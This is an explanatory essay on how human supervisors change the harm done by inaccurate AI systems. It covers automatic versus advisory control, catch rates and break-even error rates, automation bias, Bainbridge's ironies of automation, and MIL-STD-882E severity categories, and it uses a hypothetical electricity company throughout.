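# What happens when an inaccurate AI system acts alone, and when a human can overrule it

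## Automatic decision systems, recommenders and the human supervisor

An organisation that uses an AI system must decide whether the system acts by itself or advises a person who acts. The choice matters more when the system is wrong, because a mistake takes effect at once if the system acts alone, whereas a person may notice it first if the system only advises. Engineers and psychologists have studied this difference since at least the 1970s, at first with machines much simpler than today's AI.

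A hypothetical regional electricity company runs a model that estimates demand from meter readings and compares it with what the lines and power stations can supply. If demand is too high, the company disconnects some customers for an hour or so, because an overloaded line can fail and cause others to fail. One January evening, a faulty substation meter sends a reading twice the true value. The model wrongly computes a shortage and outputs an instruction to disconnect 40,000 customers in the northern district.

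If the company has wired the model's output to the switches, the 40,000 customers lose power within seconds. Suppose instead that the output goes to a screen in the control room, and no switch moves until an operator presses a button. The operator compares the model's figure with the current on the line that feeds the substation, sees that they don't match, and rejects the proposal, so the customers keep their power even though the model made the same mistake.

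The version with power over the switches is an automatic decision system, whose output takes effect without a person approving it first. The version on the screen is a recommender, which proposes a decision or action that a person must accept before it takes effect. (Software that suggests films is also called a recommender, but it is a different kind of system.) The two versions differ in control authority, which is how much a system can affect the world without anyone else's agreement. "Automation" is a broader term. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines it as a device or system independently doing what a person used to do. By that definition the recommender is automation too, because it estimates demand, which a person used to do.

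The operator is the human supervisor, who is meant to notice an AI error and can reject, stop or reverse the output. An automatic system can also have a supervisor if somebody watches it and can undo its actions, for example by reconnecting a district it has disconnected. A person can hold the operator's position without really being a supervisor if they lack the information or training to overrule the system. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the user manual for the Boeing 737 MAX did not describe MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, and that pilots had no training in how to switch to manual override.

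### Counting the errors

Suppose the model produces 10,000 outputs in a year, nearly all of them "no action needed", and a real shortage exists on 20 of those occasions. The model detects 15 of the shortages and misses the other 5. It also produces 95 false alarms, reporting a shortage where there is none. In total, 100 of the 10,000 outputs are wrong, so the error rate is 1% and the accuracy is 99%.

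In the control room, operators reject 80 of the 95 false alarms and spot 1 of the 5 missed shortages on their own instruments. The catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the supervisor stops or corrects before they do harm. Here it is 81 of 100, or 81%. The other 19 are uncaught errors, which are wrong outputs that take effect because no person or safeguard stopped them. The operators also reject 3 of the model's 15 correct warnings, and each of those rejections is a wrong override.

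| In the invented year | Model acts alone | Model advises operators |
|---|---|---|
| Needless disconnections | 95 | 15 |
| Real shortages that get no response | 5 | 7 |

The 7 in the last row are the 4 misses that nobody spotted plus the 3 wrong overrides. The net effect of the human check is 80 fewer needless disconnections and two more real shortages without a response. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of failure does, which a formula for expected harm has to include.

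These operators caught 84% of the false alarms but only 20% of the misses, a difference that the overall catch rate hides. The figures are made up, and real catch rates have to be measured in experiments, but there is a reason to expect a gap in that direction. A false alarm produces a proposal that the operator has to read and accept. After a miss, the operator sees either no alert or an all-clear, and has to go looking for a problem when nothing seems wrong.

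### Why accuracy is a poor guide to harm

Real emergencies are rare, so an accuracy figure mostly reflects performance on days when nothing happens. A program that always prints "no action needed" would be wrong 20 times in 10,000. Its accuracy would be 99.8%, higher than the model's 99%, but it would be useless because it would miss every emergency.

The two kinds of error also differ in how much harm they can do. If the system can operate the switches itself, a false alarm leaves 40,000 homes without power until someone reconnects them. This is much worse for anyone on a home ventilator, but the number of customers on those switches limits the harm somewhat. A missed shortage might pass without incident, or it might end with lines failing across the region. Error rates and other accuracy figures don't measure severity, meaning how bad the outcome is in deaths, injuries, money, people affected,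 duration or reversibility.

The harm from an error also depends on whether the system advises an operator or acts alone. A false alarm from a recommender takes up a few minutes of the operator's time, and 95 a year is about two a week. A company could sensibly tune a recommender to raise alarms on weak evidence, as long as operators still believe it. The same tuning would be reckless in a model that controls the switches. A company that connects a satisfactory recommender to the switches therefore greatly changes the harm its errors can cause, even though its accuracy stays the same.

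A system can also be less accurate in use than it was in tests. Shneiderman's example is Google Flu Trends, which was meant to predict flu outbreaks so that health officials could direct resources. It did well at first, but its programmers had not anticipated later changes in search algorithms, users' behaviour and society. Its early success did not last, and Google withdrew it. Shneiderman doesn't say how far its accuracy fell. Power networks face the same problem. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers and staff of grid, rail and air-traffic operators, lists growing demand on energy and transport networks among the difficulties for AI there, because it keeps changing the patterns that a model has learned. If the company in the example tested its model on winters before the northern district bought heat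 pumps, the 99% figure applies only to those winters.

### The time available, and safeguards that need no time

A supervisor can catch an error only within the intervention window, the time between the AI error and the point after which nobody can prevent its harm. Grid operators already use a similar concept. Mussi and colleagues describe the "Last Time To Decide", the latest moment an action can begin and still take effect before the deadline. The operator calculates it by subtracting the action's lead time from the deadline.

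An overloaded line heats up and expands until it disconnects automatically. Suppose the line in the example will disconnect at 18:20 and a reserve generator needs 12 minutes to deliver power, so the operator has to order it by 18:08. If the model misses the overload and the operator discovers it at 18:10, the generator can't deliver power in time, however good the operator's judgement. Quicker remedies may remain, such as disconnecting customers, but they tend to be unpleasant.

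The time available for a decision varies widely between tasks. According to Mussi and colleagues, accidents and technical failures on a railway often call for decisions within minutes, while rerouting trains around a temporary obstruction can allow up to a few hours. Air-traffic supervisors, who decide how to divide the sky into sectors among their controllers, plan some changes one to two hours ahead and make others within minutes. Shneiderman lists airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers and implantable defibrillators as devices that leave no time for human intervention. A recommender is not an option for these devices, so their safety has to come from careful design, testing and monitoring in use.

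Time also matters after the error, because people can undo some harm. Shneiderman describes "flash crashes", in which high-frequency trading algorithms caused losses of billions of dollars within minutes, and says market managers with adequate logs can often repair the damage. Harm in medicine and power supply is harder to undo. A grid operator can restore the supply, for example, but only after people have spent a night without heating.

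When people are too slow or aren't watching, an independent safeguard can block some unsafe actions without them. This is a mechanism separate from the AI, such as a fixed limit or trip switch. The electricity company could fit its switches with a limit that refuses any single command to disconnect more than 5,000 customers. Shneiderman describes familiar safeguards of this kind, such as jet engine reverse thrusters that engage only once a strain gauge in the landing gear indicates that the plane is on the ground, and self-cleaning ovens whose doors stay locked above 600°F. Most of his examples guard against human mistakes, but he extends the idea to software that checks whether an algorithm's inputs and outputs fall within a permitted range.

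A fixed limit also blocks correct decisions, such as disconnecting 40,000 customers on an evening when that really is the right thing to do. The limit also has to be truly independent of the model. If both take their readings from the same faulty meter, the limit doesn't protect anyone from that meter's errors.

### The scale between acting and advising

Acting alone and merely advising are the ends of a scale, and a lot of real systems sit somewhere along it. The best-known version of the scale comes from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, dealt with remotely operated machines whose operators share the work with a computer, and they distinguished ten levels. In the short form that later writers usually reproduce, the levels are roughly these:

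1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows the list to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether the person hears of it.
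10. It acts on everything and takes no account of the person.

The border between recommenders and automatic decision systems lies between level 5, where the system acts only if the operator agrees, and level 6, where it acts unless the operator vetoes the action in time. If a grid operator has three minutes to veto a disconnection, the outcome depends on whether she is at her desk or on the telephone to a repair crew. At level 7 the system acts before she can intervene, so the most she can do about a false alarm is shorten the blackout.

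Researchers don't always label systems according to this distinction. For the air-traffic task, Mussi and colleagues describe a range from recommendations that supervisors evaluate and adjust to full automation, where people revise a plan only after the system has put it into effect. "Management by consent", in which the AI acts with human approval, falls in between. They count it among the higher levels of automation, but it is still a recommender in the sense defined above because a person has to approve the action.

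Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, revised the scale by dividing the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. This revision makes it easier to think about errors. In the electricity example, the model reads the meters and estimates demand in both arrangements, which differ only in how the action is chosen and carried out. The faulty meter introduces its error at the information stage, before the operator can intervene.

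The operator rightly rejected the disconnection only because they looked at the line current, which other equipment had measured. If all the figures on the operator's screen had come from the same meter, the operator would have seen a convincing shortage and approved the disconnection. This would have been a correlated error, a mistake that the AI and its supervisor both make because they rely on the same faulty data or reasoning. Parasuraman and colleagues also stress that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. Somebody who used to estimate demand now checks an estimate, and skill at one of these jobs doesn't guarantee skill at the other.

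Shneiderman objects to the single scale because it makes every increase in automation look like a loss of human control. He treats automation and control as two separate dimensions, and argues that complex and poorly understood tasks need designs that are high on both. He also cites Sheridan's remark in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. The objection has some force for judging harm, because level 6 covers both a five-second veto period and a half-hour one, which are very different arrangements. But Shneiderman's own scheme classes airbags and pacemakers as high in automation and low in human control. When the time to intervene is short enough, more automation still means less human control.

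### Critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would endanger life or disrupt a society, such as power, water, transport and communications. It also includes cloud computing, to the extent that hospitals, banks and these other services run on it.

Errors in such systems tend to spread. When electricity can't flow along one line, it flows along the others and may overload them. Operators therefore check that the network stays within its limits both as it stands and after an outage of any single element, a condition that engineers write as N − 1. A wrong switching command can use up that margin without any visible damage, and the next ordinary fault, which the network should have survived, then spreads. Railways have a milder version of this problem. Mussi and colleagues note that on a dense network one local rescheduling decision can affect the whole flow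 of traffic, with effects that continue over time.

An error in one service can spread to the services it supplies. Suppose the northern district contains a water pumping station, a railway signalling centre and a mobile-phone mast whose battery lasts four hours. Wrongly disconnecting the district would disrupt water, rail and telephones, each after a different delay. The proposal on the operator's screen gives a number of customers but may not mention the pumps, so even a careful operator can approve a disconnection without knowing how severe it would be.

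Relying on a human to overrule an AI system assumes that the operator is careful. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence contradicts it, can lead a supervisor to carry out a wrong instruction or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Mussi and colleagues describe a hypothetical grid emergency in which an operator trusts the AI's recommendations too much and neglects the manual steps that would relieve a congested line, and the failure cascades into widespread outages.

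The same article argues that final decisions in safety-critical networks should stay under human supervision, but concedes that the feasibility of such oversight is an open question. The case for the recommender therefore depends on how much harm the human check removes, and under what conditions, which the article does not measure. If operators approve nearly everything, the company in effect has an automatic decision system with a short delay and a person who can be blamed for its errors. But even a rather inaccurate model may be tolerable if operators catch most of the errors that matter, including in a control room where the model could never safely act alone.

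## How the human check changes expected harm

Suppose an AI system makes n decisions, a share e of them are wrong, and each wrong decision causes a loss L. If the system acts alone, its expected harm is

n · e · L

Expected harm is an average over many such batches of decisions, so the harm in a single year can be much higher or lower. With 10,000 decisions and an error rate of 5%, the system makes an average of 500 errors, for an expected harm of 500 L.

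A human supervisor changes this sum in two ways. She stops a share c of the wrong outputs (the catch rate), so a share 1 − c of them still take effect. But she also rejects a share f of the correct outputs, and each of those wrong overrides causes a loss K. With a supervisor, the expected harm is therefore

n · [e(1 − c) · L + (1 − e) · f · K]

Take a supervisor who catches 55% of the errors and wrongly rejects 2% of the correct outputs, and suppose for now that a wrong override costs as much as an uncaught error, so L = K. (These percentages are only for illustration. Measured catch rates vary a lot with the task.)

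| Out of 10,000 decisions | AI wrong 5% of the time | AI wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors if the AI acts alone | 500 | 100 |
| Uncaught errors with a supervisor | 225 | 45 |
| Wrong overrides | 190 | 198 |
| Total failures with a supervisor | 415 | 243 |

The supervisor reduces failures from 500 to 415 with the less accurate AI but raises them from 100 to 243 with the more accurate one, even though she is equally good at her job in both cases. With the more accurate AI, she has only 100 wrong outputs to catch and 9,900 correct ones that she might reject by mistake.

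### The break-even error rate

The supervisor reduces harm if the errors she catches would have cost more than her wrong overrides do, which means that e·c·L has to be greater than (1 − e)·f·K. Solving for e gives the break-even error rate:

e* = f·K / (c·L + f·K)

If L = K, this simplifies to f/(c + f), which in the example is 0.02/0.57, or about 3.5%. An AI that errs less often than that does better alone than under this supervisor.

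The break-even rate falls when an uncaught error is much worse than a wrong override, as it often is in critical infrastructure. It is about 0.36% when L is ten times K, and about 0.036%, or one error in 2,750 decisions, when L is a hundred times K. Supervising the AI with a 1% error rate reduces expected harm once an uncaught error does more than 3.6 times as much harm as a wrong override. If the supervisor wrongly rejected 0.2% of the correct outputs instead of 2%, the break-even rate would be 0.36% even with equal losses.

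Failing to act can also do more harm than acting needlessly. The operators at the imaginary electricity company prevented 80 needless disconnections but left two more real shortages without a response. Their check reduces harm only if an unanswered shortage is less than 40 times as bad as a needless disconnection. It could be worse than that, because an unanswered shortage can end in a regional blackout.

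This kind of calculation has precedents. *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, a paper in NASA's archive, compares a person with a machine using each one's misses and false alarms, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the prior probability of a failure. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds the cost of the review. If a misread figure costs $200, a review costs $2 and reviewers leave 1% of the figures wrong, its rule is to review only the figures that the document-reading software is less than 98% likely to have read correctly. If a misread figure costs only $20, the threshold drops to 89%. A company that sets one confidence threshold for everything will therefore review too many trivial items or too few important ones.

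Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, prove that sending cases to a reviewer raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the AI on those cases. They tested this with an AI that predicted whether the Columbia River would be too warm for salmon. On the days sent for review, the AI was right about 93% of the time, and simulated reviewers began to improve on it somewhere between 90% and 95% accuracy.

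But their reviewer ignores the AI's answer and substitutes her own. If her accuracy is a, then c = a and f = 1 − a, so the break-even error rate is 1 − a. A supervisor who starts from the AI's answer and rejects it only for a good reason can improve on the AI while catching far fewer of its errors. The supervisor in the table catches barely half of them and still improves on an AI that is right 95% of the time.

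To use a break-even rate, a company also has to know the AI's actual error rate on the company's own kind of work. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an independent researcher's preprint on the time that AI saves, uses a standard statistical bound. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below a threshold, a company has to audit a number of outputs equal to about 3 divided by that threshold and find no errors. That comes to 84 outputs for a threshold of 3.5% and about 8,200 for 0.036%. So when errors are very damaging, it takes a long time to establish that the AI can safely work without a supervisor, and people have to check its outputs in the meantime.

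### What lowers the catch rate

The formula uses a fixed catch rate, c, but catching an error takes several steps. Curry and Gai (1976), as summarised by the American research organisation MITRE, divided the response to a failure into detecting, identifying and correcting it. An operator who detects 90% of errors, correctly identifies 80% of those, and corrects 76% of those identified errors in time has a catch rate of about 55%.

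A short intervention window mainly affects the later steps. Suppose the AI acts unless the supervisor vetoes the action, and she has enough time for only half of its errors, so her catch rate falls from 55% to 27.5%. At a 5% error rate, about 363 errors take effect. Adding the 190 wrong overrides gives 553 failures, more than the 500 when the AI acts alone. The break-even error rate rises to 6.8%.

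Lack of time causes a different kind of harm with a recommender. A wrong proposal that expires before the supervisor reaches it does no harm, but a correct one that expires is as useless as one she rejected. If she fails to reach 10% of the proposals in time, the wrong-override rate rises from 2% to almost 12%, and the break-even error rate rises to about 17%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI systems that build and defend software, gives a sensible rule for such cases: if the decision window is shorter than a competent reviewer needs, the machine should act without waiting for approval, within limits that people have set beforehand.

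Correlated errors lower the catch rate because the supervisor misses mistakes that come from bad data she also relies on. Suppose 40% of the AI's errors come from such data, and she catches 55% of the rest. She then catches 33% overall, and at a 5% error rate the total is 525 failures, again worse than with no supervisor. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026), a simulation of checks on American food benefits, assumes that an AI reading the case file can find a wage that a caseworker typed in wrongly, but not income from a job that the applicant never mentioned, because nothing in the file would point to it. A human reviewer reading the same file would miss that income for the same reason.

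If two reviewers each catch 55% of errors and their mistakes are independent, only 20% of errors get past both. With the shared bad data, 52% do. For errors in the shared data, a second source of information would help more than a second reviewer.

A supervisor may not have enough time to check every case properly. At three minutes each, 10,000 cases take 500 hours. If she has 200 hours and tries to check them all, she has to spend less time on each, and her catch rate will probably fall. She could instead review 4,000 cases properly and let the other 6,000 through. If somebody can pick out the riskier cases, so that those 4,000 contain 400 of the 500 errors, she catches 220 errors and makes 72 wrong overrides. That leaves 352 failures, fewer than the 415 there would be if she had time to check all 10,000, because she has fewer correct outputs to reject by mistake.

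The river data give some support to this. Yu and colleagues assumed that a review costs one unit, a false alarm three, and a missed day of dangerously warm water 100. One rule for choosing cases sent 93% of the AI's errors to review, but only by sending 75% of all days. It cost 1.24 units a day, about twice the 0.60 of a fully automatic system tuned to the same costs. A simple rule that sent the AI's least confident predictions to review used the reviewer on 31% of days and cost 0.42 units a day. These costs are illustrative, so the ranking might differ for a real fishery.

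Two AI systems with almost the same accuracy can need very different amounts of supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison in which two systems differed by 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Some methods for dividing cases under a fixed budget make generous assumptions. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) counts false positives only among the cases that the machine accepts automatically, which amounts to assuming that human reviewers never wrongly accept a case.

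Choosing the risky cases also becomes harder in unfamiliar conditions. When Yu and colleagues moved their system to ten other river stations, a component that recognises unfamiliar inputs flagged every case, so the system sent everything to the reviewer. This gave the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, but only with a reviewer who never made mistakes and had unlimited time. In an unusual storm, a control room could similarly have every proposal flagged for human attention at once.

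### A catch rate that falls as the AI improves

The calculations above varied the AI's accuracy but held the supervisor's checking constant. But people tend to check less when they expect fewer mistakes. Lijo finds an odd result for how a perfectly sensible checker would behave.

In his example, a defect takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair once found, and 600 minutes to deal with if it gets through. If a defect remains, each minute of checking has roughly a one-in-five chance of finding it, which would save 590 minutes. Another minute of checking is therefore worthwhile as long as the chance that a defect remains, divided by five and multiplied by 590, is more than one. The checker stops when that chance has fallen to 5/590, or 0.85%, however inaccurate the AI is.

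| AI's error rate | Catch rate of a sensible checker | Uncaught errors in 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 85 |
| 5% | 83% | 85 |
| 2% | 58% | 85 |
| 1% | 15% | 85 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 50 |

Cutting the AI's error rate from 10% to 1% saves a lot of checking time but doesn't reduce the number of errors that take effect. Greater accuracy reduces that number only when the AI is so good that checking stops being worthwhile. Until then, reducing it requires another change, such as making errors easier to find or giving the checker a bigger stake in the consequences.

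The checker in this table knows the AI's true error rate. The danger is greater if he trusts the AI too much. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time and he thinks it's wrong 0.5% of the time, he checks nothing, and all 500 errors get through instead of 85. He also looks very productive because he spends no time checking.

Under Lijo's assumptions about how quickly people find defects, the number of uncaught errors stays exactly constant as the AI improves. Under other assumptions, it drifts. He also assumes that the checker considers all the harm an uncaught error would cause, but that harm often falls on other people. For example, a power cut can affect districts where the control-room operator doesn't live.

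Lijo tested parts of the theory, but only on an AI reviewer that compared short briefs with company filings. When he told it the drafts' true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but in an all-or-nothing way rather than gradually. When he told it that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. Human reviewers may respond differently.

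### False alarms when emergencies are rare

A single error rate also hides a problem with alarms. Suppose a detector watches for an event that is present in 1 case in 1,000. It raises an alarm in 95% of the cases where the event is present (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 95% of the cases where the event is absent (its specificity).

Out of 100,000 cases, 100 contain the event, and the detector raises an alarm for 95 of them. It also raises 4,995 false alarms among the other 99,900 cases, so only about 2 in 100 of its 5,090 alarms are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the specificity would have to be about 99.9%.

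If the detector controls the switches, it takes nearly 5,000 needless actions. A supervisor who rejects 90% of the false alarms and 10% of the real ones would reduce those to about 500. She would also miss nine or ten real events, in addition to the five the detector missed. Even then, only about 15% of the alarms she accepted would be real.

After a few hundred false alarms, the reviewer also needs some discipline to read the next alarm carefully, and she gets very little practice at recognising a real one.

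Alarms and silent cases need different amounts of checking. The error rate is 98% among the alarms and about 0.005% among the silent cases (5 misses in 94,910). With the earlier supervisor (c = 0.55, f = 0.02), reviewing the silent cases reduces harm only if a missed event is more than about 700 times as bad as a needless action. Yu and colleagues find a similar asymmetry under their assumed costs. With a perfect reviewer, a forecast of safe water is worth reviewing if it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, and a forecast of dangerous water only if that chance is above 33%.

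### How often harm occurs, and how bad it is

In the formula, the supervisor changes the number of failures much more than the loss from each, because an uncaught error does as much damage as it would without a supervisor.

The average loss can even be higher among the errors the supervisor misses. If 499 of the 500 errors each cause a loss of 1 unit and one causes a loss of 10,000, a supervisor who catches 275 of the small errors has the same 55% catch rate as before but reduces the total loss by less than 3%. If the rare severe error is also the hardest to recognise, which seems likely when it comes from a situation that neither she nor the AI has met before, her catch rate greatly overstates the protection she provides. L should then be the average loss among the errors she misses, which is harder to estimate than the average over all errors.

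A supervisor limits the severity of an error when she catches it after it has taken effect but before its effects have spread. If the electricity company wrongly disconnects 40,000 customers, the loss is about 6,700 customer-hours if an operator reconnects them after ten minutes, and 200,000 if the operator does so after five hours.

How quickly effects spread depends on the infrastructure. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's 1984 theory of "normal accidents". According to Perrow, accidents are unavoidable in a system whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, so that trouble in one part passes quickly to the next. He argues that operators can't make sense of such an accident as it unfolds. Critics reply that some organisations run hazardous systems for decades without a major accident, thanks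 to training, redundancy and a culture that takes small warnings seriously. Williams and Yampolskiy accept a view that reconciles the two, in which good practice delays accidents for a long time but daily work slowly drifts away from the written procedures.

They also write that the harm an AI can do is limited to the power people put directly in its control. This is true of automatic systems, where a fixed limit on the number of customers each command can affect reduces L even for errors that nobody notices. But it leaves out the recommender, which doesn't control the switches but can still cause a blackout if an operator believes its recommendation.

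### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known argument that supervisors of good automation will perform badly comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which deals mainly with industrial plants and takes some examples from aircraft. One irony it describes is that designers see the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can, but leave the operator with the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails.

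Bainbridge gives several reasons why that goes badly. Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years watching a screen may overcorrect and set the process swinging back and forth. The operator has to take over when something unusual is wrong, which calls for more skill than average. She also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but an operator who has to take over suddenly must act on very little information.

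Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments which found that even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Alarms can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm system fails. Some managers make operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

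In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge argues that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the person monitoring it "has been given an impossible task", since they can't tell which of its decisions to accept.

Most of these are reasons why c in the formula is low and keeps falling over the years. Some also affect f. Bainbridge quotes an observation from 1972 that operators with little to do left most of the work to the computer, but overrode it much more often when they were busy. If that holds generally, an overloaded supervisor may miss errors and also reject more correct outputs.

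The argument about vigilance applies more to automatic systems than to recommenders, because a person who has to approve each proposal isn't watching a screen where nothing happens. But she can approve proposals without reading them, much as the operators wrote down numbers without taking them in, and she may be no better than anyone else at noticing an event the recommender didn't flag.

The phrase "impossible task" fits a supervisor who has to repeat the whole decision and get a better answer than the machine, but it is an overstatement as a general claim. An operator who is much worse than the AI at forecasting demand can still catch an error when she sees that a meter reading disagrees with the current on the line. Bainbridge allows for something like this when she writes that people can judge at a more general level whether a computer's decisions are acceptable. If they must follow the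 details, she says, the computer has to work by methods and at a speed that they can follow, even when that is less efficient.

She also suggests that operators could control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on simulators, though nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. In her view, the plant should shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If no such response is possible and the consequences would be unacceptable, people shouldn't build the plant. The most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to intervene, may need the most spending on training.

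Later writers have mostly agreed with her. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) looked for the same ironies in three fields that depend on complex technology. One example is high-frequency trading, where the system may carry out many more trades while people are still diagnosing a failure. In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, Strauch (2017), who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, argues that accidents since 1983 illustrate the problems she described. He also cites an earlier experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automatic one. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply the idea to their own profession, arguing that its usual remedies of training,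 procedures, design and automation can also make a problem worse.

Bainbridge's argument doesn't show that automation increases total harm, because it is about the catch rate, and expected harm also depends on the error rate. A machine that rarely fails, overseen by a supervisor who has lost her skills, can still be safer than a less reliable machine overseen by an alert supervisor.

### When reliable systems are more dangerous

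*Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) applies Bainbridge's ideas to machine learning and examines the relation between reliability and danger. The "control problem" is people's tendency to become complacent or to rely too much on a system that usually works. The paper distinguishes limits on how much people can process, limits on attention, trusting attitudes and the loss of skill, and it concentrates on the attitudes.

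Zerilli and colleagues argue that people watch a bad system closely because they don't trust it. As it improves, they trust it more and stop looking for failures. This seems to affect experts as much as novices, and training seems mostly not to prevent it. The danger is therefore greatest with a system that is usually but not always reliable, and it falls again as the system nears perfection, because few failures are left to catch. The researchers conclude that, apart from special cases, nobody should use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions unless it is significantly "better than human" at that task.

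The formula confirms that a more accurate AI can be more dangerous if its supervisor catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose one AI is wrong 10% of the time and its wary supervisor catches 90% of the errors, so 100 out of 10,000 outputs are uncaught errors. Another AI is wrong only 2% of the time, but its trusting supervisor catches just 20% of the errors, so 160 get through. If the second AI were wrong less than 1% of the time, fewer than 100 errors would get through even if its supervisor caught none.

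How well the "better than human" rule works depends heavily on the catch rate. Suppose a person working alone gets 6% of decisions wrong, or 600 in 10,000. An AI that gets 8% wrong fails the test. Yet with the supervisor from the first example, who catches 55% of errors and wrongly overrides 2% of correct decisions, the AI produces about 544 failures, fewer than the person alone. If complacency lowers her catch rate to 20%, the total rises to 824, and rejecting the AI is correct. The rule works well for companies that can't measure their supervisors' catch rate or have found it to be low, but elsewhere it may exclude useful systems.

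An AI system can be better than humans without being near perfect, but Zerilli and colleagues also treat these as more or less the same standard. One of their examples is software that predicted US Supreme Court rulings with 75% accuracy, against 60% for a group of legal experts. The software beat the experts but was still wrong in a quarter of cases, which leaves many errors for a complacent user to miss. In a footnote, they set aside the problem of rare events on the grounds that a machine which outperforms people does so whatever the base rate. That is reasonable when comparing the machine with a person on the same cases, but how a supervisor treats an alarm surely depends on how many of the previous ones were false.

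Zerilli and colleagues don't believe anybody can cure complacency, so they look for ways round it. A second supervisor may not help much, because people who share a task tend to make less effort. They see more promise in "catch trials", in which managers deliberately insert errors to keep supervisors alert. Bainbridge had warned against making the computer appear to fail more often, since operators would stop trusting it. The trials should raise c in the formula, but her warning implies that they may raise f too. Zerilli and colleagues also concede that staff might dismiss a strange but genuine case as probably another test.

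Planted errors are also useful for measurement. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends tracking how many of them a reviewer catches, and comparing the reviewer's override rate with the machine's known error rate. A reviewer who never overrides a machine that is sometimes wrong is not really reviewing. But similar rates don't show that the overrides are correct. In the first example, the AI makes 500 errors and the supervisor makes 465 overrides, but 190 of those overrides are mistakes. Planted errors avoid this problem because the managers know which outputs are wrong.

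Zerilli and colleagues' preferred solution is to divide a decision into parts and automate only those that a machine handles extremely well. Their example is New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which receives about two million injury claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. When they wrote, it was introducing software that could accept simple claims, such as one for stitches after a cut, but could not decline any, so nobody had to watch for claims it wrongly refused. Complicated or doubtful claims went to staff. If the software wrongly accepts a claim, the corporation loses some money, but if it wrongly holds one back, a person decides it.

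## How safety standards and laws rank control authority and severity

Engineers usually have to decide how thoroughly to check a system before anyone has measured how many of its errors a supervisor would catch. Without that measurement they can't calculate expected harm, so they follow standards that base the amount of checking on how much the system controls and how badly it could fail. Legislators have begun to write similar rules for AI.

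Standards and laws reflect what engineers and legislators assume about human supervisors, which may differ from what supervisors do. For example, an engineer who has never watched an operator work can follow a standard and count that operator as a safeguard that stops nine failures in ten.

### The American military standard

*MIL-STD-882E*, a US Department of Defense standard for system safety, is unusually explicit in how it ranks control authority and severity. The department writes the standard into contracts for military equipment. Engineers also use it widely in the nuclear and aerospace industries, according to *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022).

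MIL-STD-882E dates from May 2012, and the current edition includes Change 1, dated 27 September 2023. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, lists new wording on harm to civilians and some minor edits in Change 1, but no changes to the severity or software tables. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), gives Change 1 as the latest version, and a Department of the Air Force safety instruction from May 2026, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP*, still refers to 882E. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, but that the Department of Defense had not yet decided whether to write a replacement, 882F.

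The standard has four severity categories. An accident belongs in a category if it could meet any one of the criteria.

| Category | Injury or illness | Damage to the environment | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant, irreversible | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Significant, reversible | $1 million to $10 million |
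| Marginal | At least one lost working day | Moderate, reversible | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | No lost working day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

The top category has no upper limit, so one death and a thousand deaths count the same. The categories also fit power cuts poorly because they don't account for how many people are affected or for how long. The standard's definition of monetary loss covers repairs, clean-up, injuries, liabilities and fines, but not what a day without electricity costs a household or a factory. A regional blackout would still count as catastrophic, because it would probably kill someone, but a smaller one could be rated as less severe than the people affected would consider it.

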